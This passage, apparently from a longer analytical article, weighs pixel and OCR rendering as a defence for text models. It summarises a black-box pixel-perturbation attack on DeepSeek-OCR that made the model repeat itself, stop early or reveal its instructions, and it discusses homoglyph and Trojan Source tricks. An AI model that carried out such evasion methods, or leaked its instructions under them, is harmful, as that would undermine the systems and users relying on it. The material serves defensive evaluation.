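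*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on DeepSeek-OCR that uses only the text the model returns. The attack program changes many pixels slightly in a random direction, measures how much the returned text changes, and uses the results to estimate which direction does the most damage. A fixed limit on the change to any pixel keeps the picture looking the same. In pilot experiments, the model repeated itself, stopped early or revealed its instructions. These examples don't show how often the attack succeeds.

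This method threatens systems that accept scans, screenshots or PDFs. It does not work on a moderation service that receives text and renders the image itself, because the attacker cannot edit the pixels.

### The price of a picture

Drawing text takes a fraction of a second. The larger cost comes from the length of the input, as Salesky and colleagues found for their German sentences. Training time here is relative to the subword model:

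| Input | Average length | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Subwords | 32 tokens | 1.0 |
| Single characters | 104 characters | 2.3 |
| A slice every 10 pixels | 66 slices | 2.0 |
| A slice every 20 pixels | 33 slices | 1.2 |

The settings with fewer slices generally produced worse translations. DeepSeek's compression suggests that this loss of quality will not always occur, although putting too much text into each image token makes the letters unreadable. OCR requires running a second model on every request.

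Accuracy on ordinary text is a more persistent problem. *Pixology* (2024) notes that pixel models do not beat single-language subword models on most tasks, and *Evaluating Pixel Language Models on Non-Standardized Languages* (2024) reports that PIXEL needs more training steps to adapt to a new task. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (October 2026) found the same problem with accuracy on ordinary text. However, pixel models that had adapted successfully kept more of their accuracy as typing errors increased, and could overtake token models when there were many errors. Using a pixel model for protection would therefore cause more everyday mistakes in a service that rarely sees altered text.

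#### Whose font?

Rendering text as an image protects the model only if the image matches what the reader sees. The defender has to choose a font, a size and a renderer that handles bidirectional controls correctly. If the font has no glyph for a character, the model receives a box where the reader may see a letter. The defender also has to split long texts across images of a fixed size, and a careless split cuts words in half.

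The font also determines how the model reads "paypaI", spelled with a capital I. If the font draws I and l alike, the model reads the word as "paypal", just as the reader does, which helps a spam filter recognize the imitated name. In a programmer's font, the model can distinguish the two letters, but the reader is probably looking at a different font and still sees "paypal".

#### What the picture leaves out

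Rendering text as an image loses some information about the stored characters. The Russian word сахар looks the same as "caxap" in Latin letters, so an OCR program has to decide from context which one to write. A pixel model doesn't have to make that choice, but it still has to work out the language from the surrounding words.

Rendering text as an image also hides evidence, as cleaning does. The tag character in the loan emails would not appear in the image, so a filter should check the stored text as well.

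Reading text as an image is the wrong defence when a computer acts on the stored characters. A model that reviews an image of Trojan Source code, or of the all-Cyrillic domain аррӏе.com, can make the same mistake as a person.
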